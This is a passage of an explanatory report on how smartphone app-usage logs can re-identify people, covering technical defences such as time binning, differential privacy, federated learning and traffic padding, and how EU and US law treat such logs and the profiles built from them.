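Categories can also distort research. Schmitt and colleagues cite a study of American teenagers in which Google Play's social media category left out YouTube, which every participant used. Estimates of social media use based on that category were about 30 minutes a day lower than those based on categories the researchers had assigned themselves. Suppression harms research more obviously, since data without rare apps is useless to someone studying who uses hearing-aid apps.

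### Removing app names leaves the timing

A company could delete the app names and keep only the times. Suppose an attacker has Anna's log from June and two nameless logs from July.

| Log | Times at which an app opened |
|---|---|
| Anna, June | 06:42, 06:43, 08:11, 22:50 |
| Nameless log 1, July | 06:41, 06:44, 08:12, 22:40 |
| Nameless log 2, July | 00:20, 08:55, 12:30, 17:10 |

The first nameless log is clearly the better match. Rounding the times doesn't hide the match. If the company divides the day into 45-minute bins starting at midnight, Anna's June log and the first July log become identical: two openings between 06:00 and 06:45, one between 07:30 and 08:15, and one between 22:30 and 23:15.

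Real logs show a similar pattern. Schmitt and colleagues matched people by timing alone using 45-minute bins, so rounding times to 45 minutes would not have removed any information their method used. But Tu and colleagues found in Shanghai that coarser times protect against someone who knows only a few isolated moments of use.

Hiding how much each person uses the phone may help more. Schmitt and colleagues also tested heatmaps that showed only how each person's activity was distributed over the week. The number of people matched fell from 45 to 31 of the 243 Danish teenagers and from 36 to 18 of the 262 young people in Germany, but only from 122 to 114 in the worldwide cohort. Hiding the amount of use may not fully explain these drops, because a single unusual evening also affects these heatmaps more.

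People can't easily protect themselves by changing their habits. When *one sec* began interrupting the Danish teenagers, they opened the monitored apps about a third less often, but the group's weekly pattern of use stayed almost the same. Schmitt and colleagues point out that someone trying to blend in would have to know how other people behave and adjust their daily routine to match.

### Shorter records and changing codes

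Deleting old records leaves fewer rare apps in each fingerprint. We can estimate how distinctive monthly fingerprints were during the rest of the year from the summer increases that Sekara and colleagues report.

| Apps known to the attacker | Singled out in a yearly fingerprint | Singled out in a monthly fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Five random apps | 32% | about 28% |
| Five rarest apps | 93% | about 61% |

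The monthly figures are approximate, partly because Sekara and colleagues adjusted them for the number of apps in each month. Based on these figures, short retention seems to help mainly against an attacker who knows a person's rarest apps. It also prevents researchers from studying changes over a longer period.

A company that needs a long record could give each person a new code every week or every day. To follow Anna, an attacker would have to recognise her again after each change. The test of 780 people suggests that this is possible for some people, but its software had six days of labelled data from everyone, and an attacker facing a new code each day would start with only one day of it.

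Mistakes would also accumulate with each change of code. If each link had the same 38.5% chance of being right as in that test, independently of the others, the chance of following someone correctly through five changes would be below 1% (0.385⁵). People with very regular habits would be much easier to follow than this average suggests. None of the matching studies tested codes that change, and changing them does not protect Anna if every week's record contains the same rare app.

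### Adding noise to app counts

Companies often need only totals, such as how many people use an app. Even totals can reveal something about one person, because an attacker who knows everyone else's data can subtract it. Differential privacy limits this risk by adding random noise to the results. A method M provides ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set S of possible results,

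P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

The results must therefore be almost as likely without Anna's data as with it. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Anna uses an app, a result with an ε of 1 can raise that estimate to at most 73% (e / (1 + e)).

Suppose a phone company publishes how many of its 1,000 customers used each of three apps on Monday. One customer can change each count by at most 1, or the three counts by 3 in total. The company therefore draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, with a scale of 3/ε. With an ε of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 4. This is one possible result:

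| App | True count | Noise | Published count |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | 812 | −4 | 808 |
| Bus timetable | 143 | +2 | 145 |
| Hearing-aid app | 2 | +5 | 7 |

The count for WhatsApp is accurate to within 1%, but the count for the hearing-aid app is useless. This is unavoidable, because an accurate count of two people would reveal too much about each of them. Covering more apps also requires more noise. If each person could contribute to the counts for all 443 apps, the noise scale would have to be 443. The company could instead count at most ten apps per person, which would reduce the scale to 10 but leave out some real use.

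The phone can also add noise to each person's record before sending it. For each app, it could report the truth 75% of the time and the opposite otherwise, which gives an ε of about 1.1 per app. Across 60 apps, the total is about 66, which is far too high to guarantee much privacy. About 45 of Anna's 60 answers would still be right, which could be enough to recognise her.

### One event, one day or one person

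Readers can judge a claim of differential privacy only if they know what it protects. Some guarantees cover datasets that differ in a single event, such as one opening of WhatsApp. If a company publishes the total number of openings with an ε of 0.1 per event, adding or removing one opening changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11. But if Anna opened WhatsApp 40 times, removing all 40 openings could change that probability by a factor of up to 55 (e⁴), so the method hides any particular opening much better than it hides whether she used WhatsApp at all.

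Protecting a person's whole day of app use requires limiting how many app openings each person can contribute. With a limit of 40, the noise has to be 40 times as large as the noise that protects one opening.

Noise that protects Anna in a single day's release does not protect her over a month of daily releases. In the simplest form of accounting, the ε values of separate releases add up. Suppose an attacker knows that two other customers use the hearing-aid app every day and wants to know whether Anna does too. Every day, the company publishes a new noisy count for the app, with an ε of 1 and a noise scale of 1. The attacker averages the published counts and guesses that Anna uses the app if the average is above 2.5.

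| Days of published counts | Total ε | Chance that the attacker guesses correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 70% |
| 7 | 7 | 83% |
| 30 | 30 | 97% |

The noise changes every day while Anna's habit stays the same, so averaging cancels out the noise and leaves the habit. To keep the total ε at 1 for the month, the company would have to use an ε of 1/30 each day, which makes the noise 30 times as large. More careful accounting can show that the total grows more slowly over many releases, but the protection still weakens with each one. App use is difficult to protect because companies want frequent updates about habits that change slowly.

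Differential privacy's guarantee holds even against attackers who know the method and have other data about the person. However, none of the studies that matched people by app use tested it, so they don't show how useful protected app data would be.

### Keeping the log on the phone

Some software can work without sending the log off the phone. For example, a phone lock based on app use needs to compare new behaviour only with a model of the owner, and both can stay on the phone. This avoids the risk of a central database, but it uses the phone's battery and memory and doesn't help if someone takes over the phone.

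Federated learning lets a company train a shared model while the logs stay on people's phones. A server sends every phone the same model. Each phone calculates how the weights should change to fit its own log and returns those changes. The server averages the changes from many phones, updates the model and repeats the process.

The changes can reveal the log. In logistic regression, the method that Malmi and Weber used, one training step on one person changes the weight of app *i* in proportion to

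(p − y) × xᵢ

where p is the model's prediction, y is the right answer (0 or 1), and xᵢ is 1 if the person used the app and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model predicts 0.6 for Anna and the right answer is 0. The weights of all the apps she used change by the same amount, and those of all the others stay the same. A server that receives these changes can read off her complete app fingerprint, although her log never left the phone.

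Secure aggregation reduces this risk by letting the server learn only the total of the phones' model changes. Each phone adds random numbers to its changes, and these numbers cancel out in the total. But if only one participant uses a rare app, any change to that app's weight in the total comes from that person. The finished model can also reveal who took part, because it may fit the people it was trained on better than others.

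Phones can limit the size of the changes they send to the shared model, and the system can add noise to the total, which gives differential privacy for each person. The model then learns less from unusual people, so it may work worse for them. The studies of recognition by app use relied on centrally collected logs, so their results don't show how well a federated version would perform or how much information it would leak.

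### Disguising network traffic

None of these changes stops an observer of encrypted traffic from guessing which apps a person uses. The simplest defence is padding, which adds meaningless data to make all packets the same size. Padding every packet to 1,500 bytes makes a 100-byte chat message 15 times as large but adds little to video, because most video packets are already full. An observer can still count the packets and see when they arrive.

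Sending data at a constant rate hides the timing as well, but it uses a lot of data. A phone that sent one megabit per second all day would use 10.8 gigabytes, even if its owner never touched it. Any app that needed a faster connection would also have to wait.

Defences that add less data and delay disguise only part of the pattern, and attackers can adapt to them. *Toward an Efficient Website Fingerprinting Defense* (Juarez, Imani and colleagues, 2016) added dummy packets during revealing gaps in traffic on Tor, a network that hides which websites people visit. This cut the accuracy of the best attack from 91% to 20%, while adding less than 60% more data and no delay. *Deep Fingerprinting* (Sirinam, Imani and colleagues, 2018) then trained a CNN on traffic with this defence and recognised the websites with over 90% accuracy.

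Another option is to add decoy requests. Before an app contacts a server, the phone usually looks up the server's address through the domain name system (DNS), and the company that answers can see which names the phone requests. *DNS Query Forgery* (2025) proposes adding fake requests so that a person's interests look more like everyone else's. If 15% of Anna's 100 requests concern health and the average is 10%, adding 50 fake requests on other subjects would lower her share to 10%.

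The researchers tested this on 1,000 artificial users with traces built from real app traffic. Their best method achieved half of the possible privacy improvement with less than 20% extra traffic, and full protection required about 40% to 60%. They measured privacy by how closely a profile resembles the average, which is different from how often an attacker fails to recognise someone. Anna's 15 real requests are still there, and one may reveal a very rare app. An attacker might also learn to filter out requests that aren't followed by a real connection.

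Defences for app-usage logs need the kind of test that exposed the weakness of padding on Tor. Researchers could take logs from several hundred people, apply a defence such as weekly codes or noisy times, and train the matching software on logs protected the same way. They would then measure how many people the software still matched, and how accurately they could use the protected data to estimate something ordinary, such as how much time people spend on social media.

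## How the law treats app-use records and profiles built from them

In the European Union, privacy law often still covers app-usage logs after a company has removed the names, because it also protects people whom someone could identify with realistic effort. In the United States, legal protection depends largely on the state, on what the company promised its users and on who wants the records.

### When a log without a name is personal data

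The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies only to personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. A log stored with a user's email address clearly qualifies. A log without a name qualifies if anyone has means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify the user. The GDPR's introductory text gives singling a person out as an example of such means, and lists cost, time and available technology as factors to consider.

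In 2016 the Court of Justice of the EU applied this test to IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet. A website's operator can't identify a visitor from the number alone, but the visitor's internet provider can. The court held that the number is personal data for the operator if the operator has a legal way to get the visitor's name, for example through the authorities after a cyberattack. It would not be personal data for the operator if identifying the visitor were illegal or took disproportionate effort.

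The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), EDPS v SRB, that pseudonymised (coded) data are not personal data "in all cases and for every person". The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular and sent some of them to the auditing firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form. Depending on the circumstances, the same comments could be personal data for the SRB but not for Deloitte.

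The SRB still had to tell people that Deloitte would receive their comments. The court judged this duty from the SRB's point of view at the time of collection, so it did not matter whether Deloitte could identify anyone. The case concerned the privacy rules for EU institutions, but the GDPR defines personal data the same way, as the law firm Baker Botts notes in *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

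Applied to app use, the ruling means that one log can have a different legal status in different hands.

| Who holds Anna's log | What else the holder has | Is the log personal data for the holder? |
|---|---|---|
| Phone manufacturer | Her email address | Yes |
| Advertising company | Her advertising ID and IP address | Almost certainly |
| Data broker | Other logs with names, and software to match them | Probably |
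| University | Only a code, and a contract that forbids matching | Perhaps not |

The last two rows are difficult. The main way to identify someone from the bank comments was to obtain the key to the codes. The holder of an app-usage log can instead identify someone by their pattern of use, if it has another record of the same person. The GDPR sets no minimum accuracy for such matching. Software that finds the right person among a few hundred people a fifth of the time is unreliable, but a company could choose to act on only the software's most confident matches.

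The test takes account of cost and technology, so a log can also become personal data even if its contents stay the same. If AI agents greatly reduce the cost and effort of investigating a shortlist of ten people, a method that once took disproportionate effort may become reasonably likely to be used.

California's privacy law has a similar test with extra conditions. A company can treat data as deidentified only if it can't reasonably link them to a particular person, so deleting the name column would not be enough. The company must also publicly commit not to re-identify anyone and bind recipients to the same rules by contract.

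### The failed attempt to narrow the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not itself identify the person, even if a later recipient could. The proposal went further than the court, which held in a 2023 case about vehicle identification numbers that data can be personal for the company that shares them if the recipient has realistic means of identifying someone.

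Under the Commission's version, a company that held app logs without users' names could have argued that the logs were not personal data, even while selling them to a broker that had the names.

EU governments and the EU's data protection authorities opposed the change from February 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* quotes the European Data Protection Supervisor's warning that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data." On 21 October the governments agreed their negotiating position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), which keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation.

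The Council's position is not law, and negotiations on a final text can begin only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position. The existing definition and the court's interpretation of it therefore still applied in early December 2026.

### Is app use biometric data?

Researchers call app use a behavioural biometric, but this does not make it biometric data in law. Legal definitions differ, so the data used by a program that learns to recognise 1,000 customers by their app use could count as biometric under one law but not another.

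| Law | What counts as biometric | Does the program use biometric data? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Personal data produced by specific technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, if they allow or confirm unique identification | Possibly, if it recognises people reliably |
| EU AI Act | Much the same, but without the condition about unique identification | Possibly, even if it is less reliable |
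| California's privacy law | Physiological, biological or behavioural characteristics used, or intended for use, to establish identity | Probably |
| Illinois's biometric privacy law | Retina or iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry | No |

Under the GDPR, the raw log would not be biometric data. A holiday photograph is likewise ordinary personal data until someone processes it with technology that can identify the people in it. The list of numbers that the program calculates from Anna's log would be more likely to qualify as biometric data. If it did, and the company used it to identify her uniquely, the company would need her explicit consent or another of the GDPR's narrow exceptions.

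Two questions are unsettled: how accurate a method must be before it "allows" unique identification, and whether choosing apps is a behavioural characteristic at all. The AI Act's introductory text mentions gait and keystrokes, which reflect how a body moves, whereas using Signal instead of WhatsApp is a decision, more like subscribing to a particular newspaper. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the Act make a similar distinction for software that detects emotions, treating the way someone types as biometric but not the text they write. An app-usage log falls somewhere between the two, since it records both which apps a person chooses and the rhythm of their use.

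The AI Act's shorter definition looks broader, but the Act's introductory text links the term to the GDPR's definition. A court could therefore still require the condition that the shorter definition omits.

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned most systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. If app use counts as biometric data, the ban could cover software that guesses these traits from an app-use log. The Act's rules for high-risk biometric systems exempt a phone lock that only confirms the owner's identity, but they might apply to software that searches many people's logs for a suspect.

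California's definition of biometric information fits app use best. Its open list of examples includes typing rhythms, as well as sleep and exercise data that contain identifying information. The sleep and exercise data are similar to the daily routines visible in an app-use log. The definition also depends on purpose, so the same log is biometric information when a company uses it to establish who a user is, but only ordinary personal information when the company uses it to count app openings.

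The Illinois law, which has the closed list, also provides the strongest remedy. People there can sue a company directly for $1,000 if it broke the law negligently, or $5,000 if it did so intentionally or recklessly. Anna could not sue under this law because her app use is not on the list.

### When an inferred trait is sensitive data

The GDPR gives special protection to data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, and to data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Many traits that software can infer from app use are not on this list, including all seven that Cai and colleagues' model predicted, such as age and marital status. The special rules also would not cover an advertiser looking for people in financial difficulty, though the GDPR's ordinary rules would still apply.

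Data can count as sensitive even if they only allow someone to infer a trait on the list. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's partner can reveal the official's sexual orientation, because readers can deduce it. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that data about visits to websites and apps are sensitive if they reveal such a trait, regardless of whether the information is correct or the company was looking for it. In 2024 it treated orders for medicines as health data even though customers might have been buying them for someone else.

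Norway's data protection authority has applied these principles to app use. On 2 October 2026 it fined Xandr, an advertising technology company now owned by Microsoft, NOK 92 million (about €8.5 million). Xandr had processed information about Grindr users during advertising auctions. The European Data Protection Board's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* lists this information as an advertising ID, an IP address and the fact that someone was using Grindr. The Norwegian authority found that these were personal data and data about sexual orientation.

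The Grindr decision is probably the most relevant one for app-usage logs, since a single entry with an app's name and a device code was enough. It does not cover every inference. Grindr's name points to one trait, whereas a model that estimates depression from 80 apps combines many weak clues.

The Court of Justice has not said how probable an inference must be for the underlying data to count as sensitive. If any probability above chance were enough, almost every app-usage log would qualify, because models can guess something about nearly everyone. A near-certainty requirement, however, would not cover the harm to people whom software wrongly labels. A workable boundary might depend partly on what the holder does with the log. A company that calculates a depression score for each customer is much more clearly processing health data than one that stores the log for billing.

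California's law treats information as sensitive when a company analyses it to learn about someone's health or sexual orientation, and lets people limit how the company uses it. The right to limit use does not apply if the company isn't trying to infer characteristics about a person. Inferences that a company uses to build a profile are also personal information, so Anna can ask to see them.

Washington State has stricter rules for health information. Its 2023 My Health My Data Act also covers information about health that a company infers from other data, including with machine learning. A company needs consent to collect such information for anything beyond the service the person requested, and signed authorisation to sell it.

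### What consent and the rules on profiling require

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and for sensitive data it must also be explicit. Xandr did not ask Grindr's users for consent and relied on the consent Grindr had collected, which was invalid. Xandr claimed it was only following Grindr's instructions (Rijo, 2026, *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows*). The Norwegian authority held that Xandr made its own decisions about the data and shared responsibility for them. A company in that position must check for itself that the consent covers what it does with the data.

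That rule is hard to meet in advertising auctions, where one request can reach many companies. Enforcement is also slow. The Norwegian Consumer Council complained in January 2020 about data that Grindr had shared under an older consent system, and the decision came nearly seven years later. Rijo reports that Xandr deleted documentation during the investigation. Xandr can still appeal.

A separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires a company to get consent before reading information from someone's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person requested. The rule applies even if the information is not personal data, so an app developer can't avoid it by leaving out names. Under the Council's position on the Digital Omnibus, companies would no longer need consent for measuring audiences or keeping a device secure. White's summary does not show whether "audience measurement"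 would extend beyond counting how many people open an app to recording the order in which each person opens several apps, which is more intrusive.

The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as health, interests or economic situation. It does not ban profiling in general, but people can object to profiling for direct marketing, and the company must then stop. Stricter rules apply when software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing someone insurance.

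Those rules can apply even to a company that only sells a score and leaves the decision to its customer. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a score counts as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A broker that sold insurers a depression score based on app use could face the same argument.

These rights help only people who know about the profile. In the earlier example of a rare health condition, software wrongly flagged 990 people out of 10,000. All of them could ask the company to correct its records, but few would have any reason to ask.

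### Selling app-use records in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, and several of its cases concern data that companies described as anonymous. In 2024 it accused Avast, whose software promised to protect people from online tracking, of selling their browsing records through a subsidiary. The records had no names, but each browser kept the same identifying code, so a buyer could follow one person's visits over time. Avast paid $16.5 million and agreed not to sell browsing data from its products for advertising.

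An app-usage log with a fixed code for each person has the same weakness. The FTC addressed app use more directly in its lawsuit against the data broker Kochava, which it alleged sold records of individual people's app use as well as their locations. In another case, the FTC accused Mobilewalla of keeping data from advertising auctions the company had not won. The resulting order bars Mobilewalla from collecting auction data for any purpose other than taking part in the auctions.

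These orders bind only the companies in each case. They show other companies what the FTC considers illegal, but a firm that collects similar records may dispute that its own practices are unfair.

California's Delete Act requires data brokers, companies that sell personal information about people with whom they have no direct relationship, to register with the state. Since January 2026, residents have been able to use one website to ask all registered brokers to delete their data. Since August 2026, brokers have had to collect these requests and act on them at least every 45 days. A broker can owe $200 per day for each request it ignores, so ignoring 1,000 requests for 30 days could cost $6 million.

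The act has two gaps for app-use logs. First, a phone manufacturer has a direct relationship with its customers, so it is not a broker for the logs it collects from them. Second, the system matches people by details such as email addresses, phone numbers and advertising IDs, so a log stored under a broker's own code might not match any request, even if the pattern of use would be enough to recognise Anna.

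Since 2024, federal law has also barred data brokers from transferring Americans' sensitive data to companies or governments controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The law defines sensitive data to include a person's online activities over time and across websites or online services, which could cover a log assembled from several apps.

### Searches and purchases by the US government

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts government searches. For decades, under the third-party doctrine, it gave little protection to information people had given a company, such as the phone numbers they dialled. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for long-term records of a phone's location.

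The US Supreme Court extended this exception on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*, ruling 6 to 3 that obtaining even a couple of hours of someone's location history is a search. After a bank robbery in Virginia, police had obtained a warrant for Google's records of every phone within 150 metres of the bank.

Like the proposed search for a suspect's new phone among 1,000 candidates, the robbery investigation began with a group of mostly innocent people and narrowed it down. According to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), Google first supplied data on 19 devices without names. The police then requested more data on nine of them, and finally the names of three users. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the warrant for this procedure was valid. Two justices would have held that it was not, partly because no judge supervised the later steps.

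*Chatrie* concerned location, so its application to app-usage logs is open. There are good arguments on both sides:

- App use can expose a person's religion, health and relationships as clearly as location can. The court also emphasised that people don't truly choose to share information that their phones generate in ordinary use.
- An app-usage log shows which services someone contacted, much as a list of dialled numbers does, and the court left the older ruling on dialled numbers in place. Most people also never look at the log their manufacturer holds, whereas the court noted that many people use Google's location history as a personal journal.

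People don't look at their phone company's location records either, yet *Carpenter* protected those, which weakens the second argument. In a dissent, Justice Alito warned that the majority's reasoning might extend to Amazon purchases and Google searches. WilmerHale thinks a type of record is more likely to be protected if it reveals more about someone's personal activities, which favours protecting detailed app logs.

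NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) adds that Google has since moved location histories from its servers to people's phones. Police could no longer get those histories from Google, even with a warrant. Storing app-usage logs only on the phone would likewise prevent police from getting them from a company, and police generally need a warrant to search the phone itself.

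The Supreme Court's rulings concern data that the government demanded from companies, not data it bought from brokers. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for purchased data. After *Chatrie*, CyberScoop reported that Don Bell of The Constitution Project was calling on Congress to ban such purchases without a warrant.

The House of Representatives passed a ban in 2024, but the Senate did not vote on it. Montana's 2025 ban applies to state and local agencies and covers several kinds of electronic data. Congress had another chance to pass a ban in 2026, when Section 702, which allows surveillance of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, expired. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026), published that August, argues for using the lapse to close loopholes that allow warrantless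 surveillance of Americans.

### Ethics review of research

Researchers usually need approval from an ethics committee before they collect sensitive data about people. Schmitt and colleagues describe a different procedure for each of the three cohorts in their study.

| Cohort | Review |
|---|---|
| Denmark, aged 13 to 17 | A government agency reviewed the study internally; Danish rules did not require a research ethics committee |
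| Germany, aged 14 to 25 | An internal assessment decided that no formal ethics vote was necessary |
| Worldwide | A university ethics committee reviewed the study and raised no objections |

The German exemption was based on the assessment that the data were "neither sensitive nor suitable for identifying individuals". Software has since matched 57 of the 262 people in that cohort to their own later logs. The software did not name anyone, so this does not fully refute the assessment, but someone with a named log from one of these people could use the same method to put a name to that person's unnamed logs.

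The claim that the data were not sensitive is also doubtful as a general rule. Grindr was the 17th most opened app in the worldwide cohort, with 22,334 attempts to open it. After the Norwegian decision, researchers in Europe would find it hard to argue that records of opening it reveal nothing sensitive.

Schmitt and colleagues now recommend treating app-use records as potentially identifying and sensitive by default. They want committees to assess the risk of re-identification explicitly, particularly in studies of minors, instead of assuming the risk is low because the records contain no content.

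American rules allow the same mistake. Under the main federal regulation on research with people, private information is identifiable if the researcher can "readily" ascertain whose it is. A committee could reasonably decide that coded app logs do not meet this standard. The regulation requires government agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years, so they could take better matching software into account.

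A review committee could usefully ask what other records the researchers hold, who else will receive the logs, and whether the study needs exact times and app names. It could also require a matching test like the one by Schmitt and colleagues before the researchers share anything.

### Should the rules be stricter?

One argument for stricter rules is that people can't replace their habits as they can a password. They also rarely know who holds a log or what someone has inferred from it, so they can't easily protect themselves by choosing a different product. Investigating a named person costs far less than it used to. If regulators wait for a documented case of harm from app logs alone, companies may by then have distributed years of records that nobody can get back.

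Weaker definitions could also make it harder for people to discover misuse. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) describes a study in which the European Trade Union Institute concludes that the Digital Omnibus would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used their right to request data in disputes over their working conditions. A worker whose employer monitors app use on a company phone would depend on the same right.

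If app use counts as biometric data, a strict consent rule could prevent some useful security checks. Security software has to examine the behaviour of whoever is using the phone, including a thief, who will not consent. White reports that the Council's position would allow the use of sensitive data in biometric verification, with new safeguards. A phone lock that never sends its model to a company seems a good candidate for such an exception.

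Studies of depression often have too few participants, and combining datasets from several universities would help. But Schmitt and colleagues can't release their raw data because people in it are recognisable, so other scientists can't fully check the results. Access to the 15 students' logs, for example, would let others check the CNN's score. The GDPR allows research with sensitive data under safeguards, so giving outside researchers secure access may be better than either publishing the data or keeping it secret.

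The case for strict treatment is weakest for ordinary analytics. A small developer that wants to know how many people use a feature gains little from knowing who they are. The GDPR already takes some account of this by not requiring a company that can't identify the people in its data to collect more information just to answer their requests.

Businesses want broader relief. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, published by Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, criticises the Council for retreating from simplification. According to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, the Commission said the package would save businesses €5 billion by 2029. That figure covers changes to several laws, so it does not measure the cost of treating nameless logs as personal data. Berjon, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, disputes that lighter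 rules would make Europe more competitive. He argues that businesses invest where they can rely on clear protections, and that many of the Commission's proposals would work against its own aims.

The best argument for a narrower definition of personal data is that companies have less reason to remove names from logs if coded logs carry the same legal duties as named ones, even though removing names reduces the damage from a leak. But if the definition depended only on whether each holder could identify people by itself, a company could keep names in one firm and logs in another, and claim that the second firm holds no personal data. The EU's current approach reduces this risk by considering how the holder could realistically get the missing information.

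Rules could instead depend more on how records are used, with strict limits on recognising people, inferring sensitive traits and selling individual records, and lighter limits on counting. This would spare much security and analytics work from the strict limits. But a company can collect a detailed log for a harmless purpose and find another use for it years later, so the rules would also need to limit how long companies keep the records.
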